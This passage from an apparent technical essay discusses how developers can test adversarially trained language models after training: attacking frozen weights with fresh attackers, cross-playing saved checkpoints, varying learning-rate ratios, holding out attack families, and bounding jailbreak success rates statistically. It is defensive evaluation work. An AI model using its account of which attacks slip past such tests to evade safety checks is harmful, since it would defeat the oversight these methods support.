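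*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), a Chinese-language account by 卜, describes a review process in which a colleague outside the authoring team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The account mentions training dynamics when it covers investigations of serious incidents, in which researchers remove components or resample parts of the run to find the cause. The requirements it lists for starting or continuing a run don't include evidence that training has converged or reached an equilibrium.

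OpenAI adds in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before each new stage. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned. This approach suits a claim about φ(x), which must be rechecked whenever the weights change, but it helps less with predicting how a run will end.

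### Attacking the frozen model

No practical test can prove that φ(x) is small for a large language model, but a test can refute the claim. The most direct one repeats the inner maximisation after training:

1. Freeze the model's weights.
2. Choose several attackers that have never trained against this model, with different starting points.
3. Train each attacker until it stops improving or uses up its budget.
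4. Compare the highest loss that any of them causes with the loss recorded during training.

One attack that causes a loss above c refutes the claim that φ(x) is at most c. If a new attacker clearly beats the training attacker, the training attacker wasn't playing a best response, so the claim of equilibrium is also false. Anil and colleagues tested their verifier this way. If every attacker fails, the claims are still unproven, because there may be a successful attack that none of them found.

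Several starting points are important because each search may reach a different local maximum. In the game f = 0.2xy − cos y, with the model frozen at x = −1, gradient ascent from a random starting point between −2π and 2π reaches the stronger of the two main attacks half the time. Five random starts would miss it only about 3% of the time. A dangerous prompt may be much harder to find than this attack, and attackers that start from the same language model may all miss the same prompts.

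### Playing checkpoints against each other

Cross-play needs no further training. The developer saves the model and the attacker at regular intervals and later plays every saved model against every saved attacker. The table shows cross-play for f = xy, with four checkpoints a quarter of a cycle apart.

| Saved model | Attacker 1 (y = 1) | Attacker 2 (y = 0) | Attacker 3 (y = −1) | Attacker 4 (y = 0) |
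|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model 1 (x = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 (x = −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 (x = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 4 (x = 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The latest model has a loss of 1 against the oldest attacker but 0 against the latest one, so the latest attacker is not playing a best response. The model has also lost a defence it once had. The diagonal alone would make the run look settled, because the loss between the current players is 0 at all four checkpoints.

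The highest loss in the last row is also a lower bound on φ for the latest model. This bound may be far below the true value, because cross-play uses only attacks that training has already produced. Tseng and colleagues' Go program kept beating its old adversaries but lost to new ones.

### Changing the ratio of learning rates

To check whether the result depends on the training schedule, the developer can start runs from the same weights with different values of τ, such as 1, 4 and 16. Repeating each value with several random seeds shows how much results vary when τ is fixed. The developer should then compare how the final models behave and how much loss new attackers can cause, rather than comparing weights, because networks with different weights can behave alike. If results differ more between values of τ than between seeds, the developer can't simply present one of them as the solution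 of the game.

Another version restarts training from the final weights with a small disturbance and a higher ratio τ. At the spurious point in ½x² + xy + ¼y², a disturbance shrinks when τ = 1 but grows almost 300-fold in 100 steps when τ = 4 and the step size is 0.1. If a run moves away from its endpoint, that casts doubt on the claim of equilibrium, but the developer should repeat the test with smaller steps, because a fast follower can also become unstable by overshooting when steps are too large.

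If the endpoint doesn't move, the test has found no problem nearby, but it doesn't rule out attacks further away, such as the one at the higher peak in f = 0.2xy − cos y.

### New kinds of attack and larger budgets

A developer can test whether robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks by sorting known attacks into families, such as readable prompts, unreadable strings and long conversations, and excluding one family from training. Attackers then adapt methods from that family to the finished model, and the developer repeats the whole procedure with a different family excluded. If the excluded attacks often succeed, the training did not give general protection. For example, unreadable prompts still worked on AdvGame's defender.

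Training a separate model for each family takes a lot of compute, so developers will have to choose which families to test. Kim and colleagues propose treating the similar problem of assigning a limited number of reviewers as a security game. The developer would consider both how often each area fails and how much harm a failure does, then choose partly at random so that an attacker couldn't predict which areas would get little attention.

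The remaining test measures how the attack success rate changes with the attacker's computation. The developer freezes the model and repeatedly doubles the attacker's budget. If the success rate is still rising at the budget used in training, the training attacker could have found stronger attacks with more computation. A flat curve suggests that it could not, but this evidence is weaker because an attacker can get stuck before finding a better strategy.

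Comparing the curve with that of an undefended model shows what kind of protection training has provided. If the defended model's curve eventually reaches the same height, training has only increased the computation an attack needs. That may be enough, but anyone making the safety case must then state how much computation real attackers can obtain and explain why.

### What zero successes can show

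If an attacker succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate after n failures. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 failed attempts, it is about 0.3%.

A success rate of 0.3% may still allow many successes after release. At that rate, an attacker who makes a million attempts succeeds about 3,000 times. To be 95% confident that the chance of even one success in a million attempts is below 5%, the developer would need to run about 58 million test attempts with no successes.

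The attempts also have to be independent. If 1,000 attempts consist of ten rewrites of each of 100 requests, and rewrites of the same request always succeed or fail together, the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. A judge that misses harmful replies also raises the bound. If it misses half of them at random, zero recorded successes in 1,000 independent attempts gives a bound of 0.6% on the true rate.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score weakens the evidence further. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true attack success rate of 0.3%. Each has about a 5% chance of resisting all of 1,000 attack attempts, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A developer who picks that checkpoint has to test it again with new attempts.

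Even a perfectly run test bounds only the success rate of the attacker it used. A better attacker may succeed with a prompt that this one almost never sends.

Mądry and colleagues found no extreme outliers in 100,000 random restarts around an image. By the same formula, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of random starts for that image lead this search to such an outlier. Another search method might find one easily.

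For families of attack, the samples are much smaller. If a developer holds out five families and none succeeds, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of families that would succeed. This bound assumes the five are a random sample of everything attackers might try, but a developer can only hold out methods that somebody has already thought of.
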